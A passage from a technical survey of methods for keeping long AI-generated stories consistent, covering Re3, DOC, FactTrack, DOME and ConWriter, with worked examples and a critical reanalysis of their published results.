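An author can date the key's move by hand, as in Novelcrafter, but a program that does this for every fact needs a rule for telling a change from a contradiction. "The key is in the drawer" and "the key is in the hollow book" conflict only if both are true at the same time. *TOKI* (2026), a paper on the long-term memory of AI agents, defines two facts as contradictory when they have the same subject and relation but different objects, and their validity intervals share at least one instant.

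The definition doesn't specify how to find the intervals. The simplest method, ending the old fact whenever the text gives a new value, would never detect a contradiction because no two values would overlap. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), which tests models on interactive stories, gives an example of an error this method would miss. In a story based on *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a raft is fully inflated after a trip down the rapids. In a later scene at a village, the raft is deflated, although nothing has let the air out. To catch this error, a checker must determine whether any event caused the change.

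### Re3: a table without dates

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, described the early GPT-3 framework that plans, drafts, rewrites and edits a story. Its stories ran to between 2,000 and 2,500 words, but the model could read only about a third of that at a time. The editing step therefore kept a table of attributes for each character, such as age, occupation and relationships. It worked as follows after every new passage:

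1. GPT-3 lists facts about a character three times, and the program keeps those that at least two of the lists support.
2. A smaller version of GPT-3 turns each fact into an attribute and a value, such as "gender: female".
3. If the attribute is new, the program adds it to the table. Otherwise, a classifier judges whether the old and new values contradict each other.
4. If they do, GPT-3 edits the passage to remove the conflict.

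To test the detection, Yang and colleagues generated 50 pairs of contradictory character descriptions and a story for each description. Matching every description in a pair with both stories gave 200 combinations, half of them contradictory. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a checker gives a random contradictory combination a higher score than a random consistent one, so guessing scores 0.5. Comparing every sentence of the description with every sentence of the story scored 0.528, and comparing only the most relevant sentences scored 0.610. The attribute table scored highest, at 0.684, but would still rank a contradictory combination below a consistent one nearly a third of the time.

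Correction was also unreliable. GPT-3 could fix isolated details, but it struggled with larger changes and sometimes altered things that were right. Readers marked factual inconsistencies or oddities in 29% of the stories with the editing step and 26% of those without it, which is not a significant difference. But these readers might have missed a real improvement. They were told to read or skim two stories in about five minutes, and they agreed with one another little more often than they would have by chance.

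Some of the false alarms came from attributes that change during the story. If the table lists Ines's location as Lisbon, her arrival in New York looks like an error, and the editing step may move her back to Lisbon. The table also holds only one value per attribute, so a character who makes a second friend can trigger a false alarm. The system tracks only characters, so the key would have no table.

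*DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022), the successor to Re3, drops the editing step. Instead, the model tries to infer a new fact about each character whenever that character appears in the outline. When it writes a passage, it receives only the facts inferred up to that point. Each fact therefore has a start point but no end point, so the model could still receive the fact that Ines is in Lisbon when it writes the scene in New York.

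### Before-facts and after-facts

*FACTTRACK* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system, FactTrack, that records when each fact stops being true as well as when it starts. The paper appeared in 2025 at NAACL, a major conference on computational linguistics. FactTrack checks a story's outline before a model turns it into prose. Errors are easier to fix at that stage, and Yang and colleagues had found with DOC that errors in the outline led to further errors in the draft.

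For each event in the outline, FactTrack has a language model list pre-facts, which hold until the event, and post-facts, which hold once it is over. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, Eva buys a book and leaves the store. "Eva is in the store" is a pre-fact, and "Eva owns the book" is a post-fact. A fact that holds throughout the event goes on both lists.

This division separates changes that an event causes from changes that must already have happened before it. "The raft is inflated" is an after-fact of the rapids scene, and "the raft is deflated" is a before-fact of the village scene. No event between the two scenes has an after-fact that ends the first fact, so the two facts conflict. If a rock punctured the raft between the scenes, "the raft is deflated" would be an after-fact of that event, and the village scene would be consistent.

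### How FactTrack dates and compares facts

An outline for FactTrack is a tree in which each event can have several sub-events. The program represents the whole outline as a line from 0 to 1 and divides each event's interval, from l to r, equally among its k sub-events:

```
start of sub-event i = l + (i − 1) × (r − l) / k
end of sub-event i   = l + i × (r − l) / k
```

If an outline has three main events, the second runs from 1/3 to 2/3, and the first of its three sub-events runs from 1/3 to 4/9. The program leaves a gap of about a millionth between neighbouring events, so each ends just before the next begins. The positions follow the order of the outline rather than the order in which events happen in the story, so a flashback would be in the wrong place.

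FactTrack keeps one list of before-facts and one of after-facts, and stores a start and an end with every fact. For each fact of a new event, it does the following:

1. It assigns the widest possible interval. A before-fact holds at all times up to the start of the event, and an after-fact holds at all times from the end of the event.
2. It shortens the new fact if necessary. For an after-fact, the program looks forward through the later after-facts and ends the new one where the first conflicting one begins. For a before-fact, it looks backward through the earlier before-facts in the same way.
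3. It compares the new fact with the other list, looking for a contradiction between an earlier event's after-fact and a later event's before-fact.
4. If it finds none, it stores the new fact and shortens any older facts on the same list that conflict with it. If it does find one, a language model can rewrite the new event.

In step 3, a conflict in content is not enough. If the before-fact holds from b₁ to b₂ and the after-fact from a₁ to a₂, the program reports a contradiction only when

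```
b₁ ≤ a₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ a₂
```

The after-fact must still hold when the later event begins, at b₂, and the before-fact must already hold when the earlier event ends, at a₁. Lyu and colleagues chose this strict condition to reduce false alarms caused by mistakes in the lists.

### The key in three scenes

Suppose the outline contains only the first three scenes of the Ines story, and in scene 3 she opens the drawer and finds the key gone. To make the gaps visible, let scene 1 run from 0 to 0.33, scene 2 from 0.34 to 0.66, and scene 3 from 0.67 to 1.

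| Scene | Fact | Type | First interval | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines is holding the key. | Before | up to 0 | up to 0 |
| 1 | The key is in the drawer. | After | from 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.66 |
| 2 | The key is in the drawer. | Before | up to 0.34 | 0 to 0.34 |
| 2 | The key is in the hollow book. | After | from 0.66 | from 0.66 |
| 3 | The key is not in the drawer. | Before | up to 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.67 |

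Scene 2 begins with the key in the drawer, where it was at the end of scene 1. Scene 2's after-fact puts the key in the hollow book, so the program ends the drawer fact from scene 1 at 0.66. That fact no longer holds when scene 3 starts at 0.67, so the empty drawer is a legitimate change.

Now suppose Ines finds the key in the drawer. The before-fact of scene 3 becomes "the key is in the drawer", with an interval from 0.34 to 0.67. It conflicts with the after-fact of scene 2, "the key is in the hollow book", which holds from 0.66 onwards. Since 0.34 ≤ 0.66 ≤ 0.67 and the after-fact has no end, the condition is satisfied, and the program correctly reports a contradiction.

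The program can also add events out of order, which is useful because the outliner writes all the main events before their sub-events. Suppose the outliner later divides scene 2 into three steps: Tomas forces the lock, takes out the key and hides it in the book. The middle step runs from about 0.45 to 0.55, and its after-fact is "Tomas is holding the key". The program finds that the hollow-book fact starts at 0.66, so it gives the new fact an interval from 0.55 to 0.66. It then moves the end of the drawer fact back from 0.66 to 0.55.

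### When two facts conflict in content

The interval arithmetic is exact, but its results depend on how well a model detects which facts conflict. FactTrack first discards pairs of facts whose meanings are too different. A small classifier then gives each remaining pair a contradiction score between 0 and 1. Lyu and colleagues trained the classifier on 18,702 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

Shortening a fact requires a score above 0.8, but reporting a contradiction requires only about 0.24. At the lower threshold, the classifier's precision and recall were both 60%, measured against GPT-4's labels.

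Because the two thresholds differ, the program can report a legitimate change as a contradiction. Suppose the before-fact of scene 3 is "the key is in the hollow book", and the classifier gives this fact and the earlier one about the drawer a contradiction score of 0.6. That score is too low for scene 2 to end the drawer fact, but high enough for the program to report a contradiction in scene 3.

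Facts that lapse by themselves cause another kind of false alarm. In one of the published failures, a pet owner laughs over old photographs with Whiskers, then is tearful when they part several events later. FactTrack reported a contradiction because it had not recorded the change of mood. It treats an after-fact as true until another one replaces it, which works better for lasting states, such as a key being in a drawer, than for brief ones, such as laughter.

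### Tests on 90 outlines

Lyu and colleagues tested FactTrack on 90 outlines written by LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. Each outline was about 2,500 words long and had 39 events on three levels. FactTrack and the baselines had to find pairs of events that contradicted each other.

The researchers had no list of correct answers. They had tried paying people to annotate the outlines, but half an hour per outline was too short, and some annotators used GPT-4. Instead, GPT-4 scored the pairs of events each method reported from 1 to 5, once after seeing only the two events and once after seeing the whole outline. The score covers both contradiction and repetition, so a high average does not necessarily mean that a method found factual errors.

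| Method | Score from the two events | Score with the whole outline |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| LLaMA2 comparing pairs of events | 1.45 | 1.64 |
| GPT-3.5 reading the whole outline | 1.56 | 1.90 |
| FactTrack with LLaMA2, random sample of 500 | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4 reading the whole outline | 2.36 | 2.86 |
| FactTrack with LLaMA2, top 300 | 2.39 | 2.78 |
| FactTrack with GPT-4, top 300 | 2.60 | 3.13 |

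With the small model, FactTrack did about as well as GPT-4 reading the whole outline, and with GPT-4 it did better. But FactTrack's result covers only the 300 pairs with the highest contradiction scores, while the GPT-4 baseline's covers nearly everything it reported. FactTrack reported far more pairs in total, about 51 per outline with LLaMA2 and 99 with GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an outline contains only three to five clear contradictions, plus several dozen partial ones. When GPT-4 was shown just the two events in each pair, it gave a score of only 1 or 2 to 87% of the random sample of FactTrack's reports with LLaMA2. FactTrack would be much more useful to someone who read only the top of its list than to someone who had to check every report.

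The paper also estimates precision by counting scores of 4 and 5 as correct, which gives 41% for FactTrack with GPT-4 and 15% for the GPT-4 baseline. This overstates the difference, because the 41% appears to come from scores given with the whole outline, and the 15% from scores given with only the two events. The two rows for FactTrack with GPT-4 appear to be swapped in the detailed results, since their averages match the opposite columns of the main table. When both systems are scored the same way, FactTrack leads by 27% to 16% with the two events alone, or by 41% to 27% with the whole outline.

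There is little evidence that the validity intervals themselves caused the improvement. When Lyu and colleagues treated every fact as permanently valid, the scores fell only from 2.41 to 2.38 and from 2.39 to 2.36. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, although Lyu and colleagues call fact tracking critical to performance. The larger gains may come from splitting events into before-facts and after-facts, or from ranking the reports by contradiction score.

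### From outlines to full texts

FactTrack did much worse on ContraDoc, a collection of documents with and without planted contradictions. Lyu and colleagues treated each sentence in a document as an event and used GPT-4o-mini as the base model. FactTrack had a precision of 52.7%, a recall of 62.8% and an F1 of 57.3%. GPT-4o-mini without FactTrack had an F1 of 10.5%, because it found fewer than 6% of the contradictory documents.

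That baseline is very weak. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* that the collection has 449 contradictory and 442 consistent documents. A program that called every document contradictory would have an F1 of 67%, well above FactTrack's. FactTrack's published percentages correspond to 282 correct reports and 253 false alarms. If the test included all the consistent documents, FactTrack flagged 63% of the contradictory documents and 57% of the consistent ones, so a flag is a very poor indicator that a document contains an error. Tan and colleagues obtained an F1 of 69.7% just by asking GPT-4o, a larger model, for contradictions.

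Lyu and colleagues attribute the low precision to borderline cases and to ambiguity when the model splits sentences into facts. The outlines themselves were also ambiguous. In one, the model wrote that some mysterious buildings were "connected to each other", and FactTrack found a conflict with a statement that they had no discernible connection, although the two statements may refer to different kinds of connection, one physical and the other not.

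*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), which gives AI agents a memory of dated facts, also identifies extraction as the weak point. Correct rules for dates help little if the program doesn't recognise that two sentences concern the same fact. The system replaced the outdated fact about 97% of the time when given template sentences that each changed one value. Extraction fell to about 44% on a test with less regular language, although the paper describes that test as flawed.

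A consistent outline also doesn't guarantee a consistent story, because the prose may not follow it. If the prose of scene 2 leaves out Tomas's move, Ines will find an unexplained empty drawer in scene 3 even though the outline passed every check. When annotators checked passages from stories written with DOC, the events in the lowest level of the outline happened in or next to the corresponding passage in 58.5% of cases. Without the component that steers the text towards the outline, the figure was only 37.8%. The model that wrote those stories dates from 2022, and current models probably follow outlines better.

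The prose also adds facts that the outline never contained, such as the scar on Ines's left hand. Wan and Chen describe a 100,000-word story that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with a rolling summary. In the story, a videotape implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so characters repeatedly give their birth dates to prove who they are. Mara says in chapter 6 that she was born in July 1987, but from chapter 7 on the date is June 1988. The judge reported 25 contradictions in the last four chapters, most of them about birth dates, ages and personal histories. FactTrack has nothing to compare the birth dates with unless the outline lists them all. To catch such errors, a system has to extract dated facts from the prose itself, as DOME does for its knowledge graph.

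## A dated knowledge graph with a changing outline: DOME

DOME (Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement) takes its facts from finished prose and plans most of the story as it writes, so what it has already written can change what it plans next. *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DOME's stories contain fewer conflicts than those of earlier systems. Three other teams have since tested DOME and got much less favourable results.

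### Planning and writing in turns

The user supplies a setting, a list of characters and a short storyline. A language model uses these to write a rough outline in five parts: exposition, rising action, climax, falling action and resolution. Wang and colleagues attribute this scheme to the mythologist Joseph Campbell, although it is better known from the nineteenth-century critic Gustav Freytag. The prompt's description of the resolution largely repeats that of the climax and has the protagonists face their main conflict, but the paper's sample outline still ends with an ordinary resolution.

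DOME then works through the five parts in order:

1. It searches the graph for entries relevant to the next part of the rough outline.
2. The model expands that part into three chapter outlines, using the entries it found and the previous chapter's outline.
3. For each chapter, DOME searches the graph again, and the model writes the prose from the chapter outline and the new results.
4. The model extracts facts from the finished chapter, and DOME adds them to the graph before the next chapter.

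Suppose the model unexpectedly has Tomas throw the key into the river in chapter 3. The outlines for chapters 4 to 6 don't exist yet, so the model can account for the loss when it writes them, if the graph has recorded it and the search finds it. But the rough outline stays fixed, so if its climax has Ines open a box with that key, the model must find a way to get the key back.

Wang and colleagues switched off the usual conversation history wherever DOME uses the graph, so the model writes each chapter without seeing the earlier ones. It can't use any earlier detail that is missing from both the chapter outline and the search results, even one from the previous page.

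### What the graph records

To fill the graph, the model goes through a chapter sentence by sentence. It looks for each verb and for the verb's subject and object "without any modifiers", and it replaces pronouns with the names they stand for. A program then adds the chapter number to each triple. For the Ines story, with each scene as a chapter, the graph might contain:

```
(key, is in, drawer, 1)
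(key, is in, hollow book, 2)
```

The chapter number shows when the text stated a fact but, unlike a validity interval, not when the fact stopped being true. The model therefore has to infer that the second entry has replaced the first. The published procedure never deletes an entry.

Leaving out modifiers keeps the entries short, but many contradictions are about modifiers, such as "left" in "left hand". A model that followed the instruction strictly would record only that Ines has a scar on her hand, which wouldn't help when a later chapter has to say which hand. The example in the prompt is less strict and keeps phrases such as "ancient diary", so the model might still record "left".

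The extraction can also miss how characters are related, as it does in the paper's sample chapter about a young man called Gabriel. The model extracted 29 entries from the chapter, including one in which Gabriel takes a deep breath and a garbled one with the subject "obstacles", the relation "they" and the object "will face". The story's rough outline apparently introduces Angelica as Gabriel's mother, but the chapter calls her his wise older sister. None of the 29 entries records how she is related to him, so the graph would not help the model get the relationship right in a later chapter.

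The entries also have few connections, so DOME's graph works more like a list of short, dated sentences than a network that a program could follow from one fact to the next. "GabrielMartin" and "Gabriel" are separate nodes, as are "Lina" and "Lina Sanchez", and no entry's object is the subject of another entry. Complete stories average 791 nodes and 405 entries. Each entry has two ends, making 810 in total, so almost every end must be a separate node unless the node count includes duplicates.

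### Choosing which facts to show

To search the graph, DOME first has the language model extract triples from the outline. It then compares the people and things in those triples with the ones in the graph, using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists. DOME retrieves the entries whose similarity is at least 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, so "Lina" should be able to match "Lina Sanchez".

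The language model then scores each retrieved entry. An entry gets one point for each element it shares with the outline (subject, object, action or event), and another if it could be useful for writing the chapter. DOME keeps the entries with the highest scores.

Four of the five points reward similarity to the plan, which isn't the same as usefulness. If the outline for chapter 3 is "Ines goes to fetch the key", a strict reading of the rules gives these scores:

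| Entry | Points for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, puts away, key, 1 | Subject, object, usefulness | 3 |
| key, is in, hollow book, 2 | Usefulness | 1 |
| Ines, has, scar, 1 | Subject | 1 |

The entry saying that the key is in the hollow book is the most important one here, but it scores no higher than the entry about the scar. All three entries might still reach the model in a story this short, but in a longer one, dozens of entries about Ines could displace the one about the book.

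Finally, the model turns the selected entries into sentences and merges those that recur, as in "Brad had an affair with Karen Spooner from chapter 1 to chapter 4". This works for an affair but can mislead when the entry describes a single event. In another published example, a detective called Kitty Pawsky is about to confront a suspect and explain the case, but according to the search results she has already confronted him "from chapter 1 to chapter 2" and solved a case. This may be because DOME adds the user's storyline to the graph at the start, so planned events look like past ones. The results also include minor details, such as her twitching whiskers.

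### Measuring conflicts with the graph

Wang and colleagues also use the graph to measure consistency. Their Temporal Conflict Analyzer first groups entries that might conflict:

| What the entries share | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject and relation | The key is in the drawer, then in the hollow book. |
| Subject, relation and object | Ines arrives in New York in two different chapters. |
| Relation and object | Ines owns the key, and Tomas owns the key. |
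| Subject and object | Ines trusts Tomas, then hates him. |
| The thing described | A garden is small, then unfinished. |

A language model describes each group in a sentence and judges whether the description makes sense, given the order of the chapters. The conflict rate (CR) is the share of entries involved in a conflict:

```
CR = m / N × 100%
```

Here m is the number of conflicting entries and N is the total number of entries. Suppose the graph for the Ines story has 50 entries, one of which puts the scar on her left hand and another on her right. If the judge counts both as conflicting and finds no other conflicts, the conflict rate is 2/50, or 4%. The two locations of the key also form a group, but the judge should accept them because a key can move between chapters.

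The conflict rate depends heavily on what the model extracts. If the model also recorded 50 sighs and deep breaths, the rate would fall to 2% without any change to the story. If it omitted "left" and "right", the rate would fall to zero. The judge's instructions are also confusing, because they ask whether the description is reasonable but define "Y" to mean there is a conflict.

### The original experiments

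Wang and colleagues used Qwen1.5-72B-Chat as the base model to generate 20 stories from premises used to test DOC, the successor to Re3. Three graduate students ranked the stories without knowing which system had written them. The table includes their average ranks for consistency, where 1 is best.

| System | Average words | Conflict rate | Readers' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 7,114 | 0.56% | 1.16 |
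| Qwen1.5-72B, direct generation | 496 | 0.66% | 4.72 |
| Re3 | 3,802 | 0.77% | 2.83 |
| DOC | 3,905 | 1.21% | 2.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct generation | 613 | 6.78% | 3.72 |

DOME also ranked first for plot completeness, plot coherence, relevance and interest. But its stories were by far the longest, and the readers judged completeness by how well a story covered the five stages built into DOME's prompt. Wang and colleagues also report that DOME's word pairs were more varied, with 12.29 bits of entropy against 9.06 for direct generation with Qwen. Length alone could explain that difference, since a 496-word text can hardly exceed 9 bits.

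The conflict rate and the readers' consistency rankings put the same system first but otherwise agree little, although the DOME paper describes the conflict rate as consistent with human preferences. Direct generation with Qwen has the second-lowest conflict rate, but the readers ranked it last for consistency. The rank correlation across the five systems is only 0.3.

DOME's conflict rate is 15% lower than that of direct generation with the same model, but this comparison involves very few conflicts. If the 20 directly written stories yielded as many entries per word as DOME's, they had about 560 entries in total, and about four of those conflicted.

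The paper's headline result is a much larger reduction of 87.61%, from 4.52% without the graph to 0.56% with it. But in the version without the graph, the model had access to only the last two rounds of its conversation, a limit that Wang and colleagues set to save computing costs. The experiment therefore shows that the graph is better than having almost no record of the earlier story, but not whether it is better than a rolling summary or the full text of the earlier chapters.

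Removing the changing outline instead raised the conflict rate only to 0.65%. That version's stories averaged 1,472 words, so its rate is not closely comparable either.

### The cost of searching

Wang and colleagues report that a 7,000-word story takes about 200 model calls and four hours. Only 16 of those calls build the graph, presumably one for the user's input and one for each of the 15 chapters. Outlining and writing take another 21. Most of the remaining 160 or so probably go to the 20 searches, because the model has to score the retrieved entries. The scoring takes more computation as the story grows, since each new chapter adds entries that can match a main character's name.

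Wan and Chen counted far more calls when they ran DOME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A 10,000-word story took 3,501 on average, compared with two for direct generation. The calls averaged only about 490 tokens of input, consistent with most of them scoring a single entry. Each story still cost only $0.76, compared with $0.02 for direct generation.

Wan and Chen raise the same objection to STORYTELLER, a 2025 plot-planning system by Jiaming Li and colleagues that also extracts entities and relations as it writes, then retrieves them before the next chapter. But they ran only DOME, so they did not measure how many resources STORYTELLER's graph uses or whether it improves consistency.

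### Tests by other researchers

In the ConStory-Bench results, DOME's error density (CED) of 1.033 puts it fourteenth of the 21 systems in the main comparison, behind many models that wrote directly. It comes fifth on the ranking that rewards length, because its stories averaged 8,399 words. More than half of its error density comes from factual details, which a store of facts should be especially good at keeping consistent. But Li and colleagues do not name the base model they used for DOME, so we can't tell whether DOME lowered or raised that model's error density.

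The ConWriter study, by a different team, avoids this problem by running both DOME and direct generation on the same three base models. Li and colleagues generated 20 stories per setting. The table lists the CED for direct generation first, then for DOME.

| Minimum length | Qwen3.5-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.166 → 0.855 | 1.066 → 0.697 | 0 → 0.129 |
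| 6,000 words | 0.411 → 0.471 | 0.642 → 0.357 | 0.253 → 0.152 |
| 12,000 words | 0.330 → 0.327 | 0.660 → 0.739 | 0.079 → 0.042 |

DOME lowered the CED in five of the nine comparisons and raised it in four. The average CED barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42.

The most striking result is the fivefold increase for Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, but that means about one error in 20 stories without DOME and six with it. If both methods were equally prone to error, seven errors would split at least this unevenly about one time in eight, so one such result among nine comparisons is unsurprising.

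This study may also have tested a reduced version of DOME. One of its tables lists only 16 to 32 model calls for stories of about 12,000 words. DOME needs 37 calls for planning, writing and extraction at the settings published by Wang and colleagues, plus more to score search results.

Wan and Chen's test gives the clearest evidence against DOME. They ran the released program, with changes mainly to control length and handle failures, and asked it for 10,000 words.

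| Base model and method | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Writing quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct generation | 9.293 | 8.705 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME | 16.765 | 4.870 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, direct generation | 7.961 | 9.233 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, DOME | 11.419 | 6.950 |

Because of the cost, they ran DOME on only 20 prompts, versus 100 for direct generation, and those 20 may have been harder than average. But the judge reported about 335 contradictions in the 20 DeepSeek stories, so the result does not depend on a few errors. If the judge listed many mistakes several times, it did so for both methods. DOME also did worse with both base models.

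### Why the graph might make stories worse

The ConWriter team suggests that a loosely controlled memory gives weaker models useful structure but distracts stronger ones, which can already keep track of a story. The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5.4-nano was the most consistent of their three models when writing directly, yet DOME lowered its CED at two of the three lengths. In Wan and Chen's test, DOME hurt GPT-5.6 Luna, the more consistent of the two models, less than it hurt DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

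Another possible explanation is that DOME writes each chapter from a selection of short graph entries instead of the earlier prose. At 10,000 words, that prose would still fit in the context window, so the graph leaves out information that there was room to include. The graph could be more useful for a novel too long for a single model call, but Wan and Chen did not test DOME beyond 10,000 words because the released program always divides a story into five acts.

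But isolation can't be the whole explanation. Wan and Chen's rolling-summary system also writes each chapter without access to the earlier prose, yet with both base models its contradiction density was slightly lower than direct generation's and far lower than DOME's. A model can evidently write chapters separately without losing consistency if it receives a good enough account of what came before.

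This makes poor extraction and retrieval the most likely causes. The published examples show both problems. Angelica's relationship to Gabriel is missing from the graph, and the search results include a statement that Kitty Pawsky has already confronted her suspect. A summary may also omit Angelica, but it presents events as a connected account, while DOME's search results are isolated statements whose order and importance the model must work out.

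The outline may also be part of the problem. The rolling-summary system had a complete chapter outline from the start, while DOME planned its chapters in stages, using the same search results it used to write the prose. A misleading entry could therefore distort the plan as well as the chapter. The low scores for writing quality suggest that DOME's stories had problems beyond contradictions. Running DOME with a rolling summary instead of its search results would help show how much of the problem comes from the graph and how much from the outline.

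## Checking each scene before accepting it: ConWriter

DOME selects facts for the model before each chapter, then accepts whatever the model writes. If the search results place Ines's scar on her left hand and the model still writes "right hand", the error goes into both the story and the graph. ConWriter also supplies facts in advance, but it compares each finished scene with its records and has the model repair contradictions before adding the scene to the story.

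### Why supplying the facts is not enough

A model can overlook a fact in its input, and the risk grows with the number of facts it must respect. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on writing tasks with several requirements. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes three given words. A response passed only if it met every requirement, and the models could not reliably meet many at once.

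Suppose a scene involves 20 recorded facts, and the model has a 98% chance of staying consistent with each one. Only 67% of scenes would then be consistent with all 20. If a checker caught 60% of the contradictions and every repair worked, 85% of scenes would be free of errors. So an unreliable checker can still help, as long as the repairs don't cause new errors.

The check has to cover the prose itself. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes a game system in which a model returns a passage of narration and a list of proposed changes to the world record, such as a player's move from the town square to a tavern. A program rejects changes that have the wrong format, exceed the actor's permissions or break the game's rules. But it doesn't check the narration, and the record doesn't include every physical detail. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger switched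 between the left and right hand.

The timing of checks also matters, especially for a novel published in instalments. Ma and colleagues designed a version of MUSE for such novels. It supplies three ledgers of established facts before the model writes a chapter, validates them afterwards, and requires the chapter to pass a check before publication. Later corrections apply only to future chapters, so an error that passes the check stays in the published text.

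### An early filter for single sentences

The idea of rejecting a model's draft predates current chatbots. *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Nye, Tessler and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which GPT-3 proposes very simple stories one sentence at a time. GPT-3 also translates each sentence into a command, and a short hand-written program compares the command with its record of people, places and objects. If Daniel has picked up an apple, for example, the program rejects "Mary dropped the apple there", and GPT-3 proposes another sentence. In 50 stories, the program rejected 53% of the proposed sentences.

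They then tried the method on short stories about families, with a smaller model as the writer. The program applied rules such as "nobody can be their own ancestor" and allowed up to ten attempts per sentence. The share of stories in which it detected no error rose from 36.4% to 93.5%. This result is nearly circular, because the same program selected the sentences and counted the errors.

A test with 80 participants gives better evidence. They saw a rejected sentence and its replacement and chose the one that made more sense. They preferred the replacement 79% or 84% of the time, depending on where the preceding text came from. When a general-purpose neural classifier did the checking instead of the hand-written rules, they preferred the replacement only 51% or 58% of the time. A system's own pass rate is a poor measure of whether its stories make sense, since the classifier had been just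 as successful as the rules by that measure, raising the share of error-free stories from 40.2% to 94.8%.

Nye and colleagues concede that someone has to write the rules by hand, so the method suits stories with only a few critical constraints. Their program for family stories ignored any relationship outside its list, such as friendship.

### How ConWriter writes a scene

ConWriter derives its rules automatically, separately for each scene, and works with existing models without further training. It begins by turning the user's request into a series of scene plans. It also records the fixed facts in its static memory, including the premise and style, and sets up its dynamic memory for facts that change. It then works through the scenes in order:

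1. It retrieves the parts of both memories that are relevant to the scene plan.
2. From these, it derives what must be true before the scene, what the scene must change and what it must not change.
3. The base model drafts the scene using the plan, the retrieved facts, these conditions and some advice specific to that model.
4. ConWriter checks the draft and works out what the story state would be if it accepted the scene, without saving anything yet.
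5. If it finds a serious violation, the model repairs individual sentences, up to a fixed number of attempts.
6. If the scene passes, ConWriter adds it to the story and its new facts to the dynamic memory.

For Ines's arrival in New York, the conditions might be:

| Required before | Required after | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ines was last in Lisbon, on Tuesday. | Ines is in New York. | Ines crosses the Atlantic by train. |
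| The voyage takes seven days. | The date is the following Tuesday or later. | Her scar moves to her right hand or disappears. |

Suppose the draft has Ines step off a train, and a porter notices the scar on her right hand. The draft places her in New York, as required, but breaks both prohibitions. The model can change "train" to "ship" and "right" to "left" and leave the rest of the scene alone. Rewriting the whole scene could fix the same errors but might introduce others.

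The first column catches events that happen too early. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* gives an example from an Iron Man story, in which the player tries to escape in a suit of armour he hasn't built yet. If the narrator lets him fly away, the benchmark's checker ends the test, whereas ConWriter would try to repair the scene.

After the repairs, ConWriter decides whether to update its memory. If V stands for the serious violations that remain in the scene or in the resulting story state, the rule is:

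```
V = 0: save the new facts
V > 0: keep the old memory
```

This prevents a detected error from overwriting the correct fact. If the last repair leaves the scar on the wrong hand, the memory still lists it on the left.

However, the published algorithm also leaves a failed scene out of the story and moves on to the next one. If ConWriter rejected the scene in which Tomas moves the key, the next scene plan could still have Ines find an empty drawer, and the reader would not know why the key was missing. The algorithm has no step for replanning later scenes.

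ConWriter also looks for signs that the model was uncertain, since passages with contradictions tend to have higher entropy. It checks uncertain sentences more closely and repairs them first, but doesn't treat uncertainty itself as an error. This is a sensible use of a weak signal, because a false alarm only leads to an extra check.

### Why passing the check is not a proof

The ConWriter paper calls its checks symbolic, but a language model makes most of the judgments, including which conditions matter and whether the prose satisfies them. If the search doesn't retrieve the scar, the list of forbidden changes won't include it. If the scene says only that "the gangway shook under her feet", the model has to infer that Ines came by ship.

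*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the decision to ordinary code. Its interactive version of *Little Red Riding Hood* stores the story state as triples, and every action has a list of triples that must already be true. The code performs the action only if it finds all of them in the stored state. This check is exact, but a language model writes the list for any new action the player thinks of, so the list can be wrong.

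Strict rules can also bring a story to a halt. In *Little Red Riding Hood*, the player is the hunter, and if he kills the wolf too early, there may be no permitted action left. Clerc and colleagues ran 100 sessions with a language model as the player, and 52% reached the intended ending. When they added a search for new events that could restart the story, 80% reached it. ConWriter can repair a scene that breaks its conditions, but it has no comparable way to change the plan when repair fails.

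### What the reductions amount to

The ConWriter team tested their system in the same nine settings as DOME (three base models at three minimum lengths), again with 20 stories in each and o4-mini as the judge. Compared with direct generation, ConWriter lowered the CED by 51% to 87% in eight settings, and both methods scored zero in the ninth. ConWriter also had a lower CED than DOME in all nine.

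These percentages sound more precise than they are, because most settings involve only a few errors. The paper reports densities rather than counts, but the counts can be estimated. Multiplying a CED by 20 gives the sum of the scores of the 20 stories, and one error in a story of w words adds 10,000/w to that sum. For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the reported CED fell by 79%, from 0.1657 to 0.0352:

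```
Direct generation:  0.1657 × 20 = 3.314    10,000 / 3.314 ≈ 3,020 words
ConWriter:          0.0352 × 20 = 0.704    10,000 / 0.704 ≈ 14,200 words
```

The first result fits a single error in a story of about 3,020 words, just over the minimum, and the second fits a single error in one of about 14,200 words. It is very likely that the judge reported one error in 20 stories both times and that the whole reduction comes from the second error being in a longer story.

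The same method gives approximate counts for the other settings. Some may be off by one or two.

| Minimum length | Base model | CED, direct → ConWriter | Reported fall | Estimated errors in 20 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.166 → 0.035 | 79% | 1 → 1 |
| 3,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.066 → 0.134 | 87% | 7 or more → 1 |
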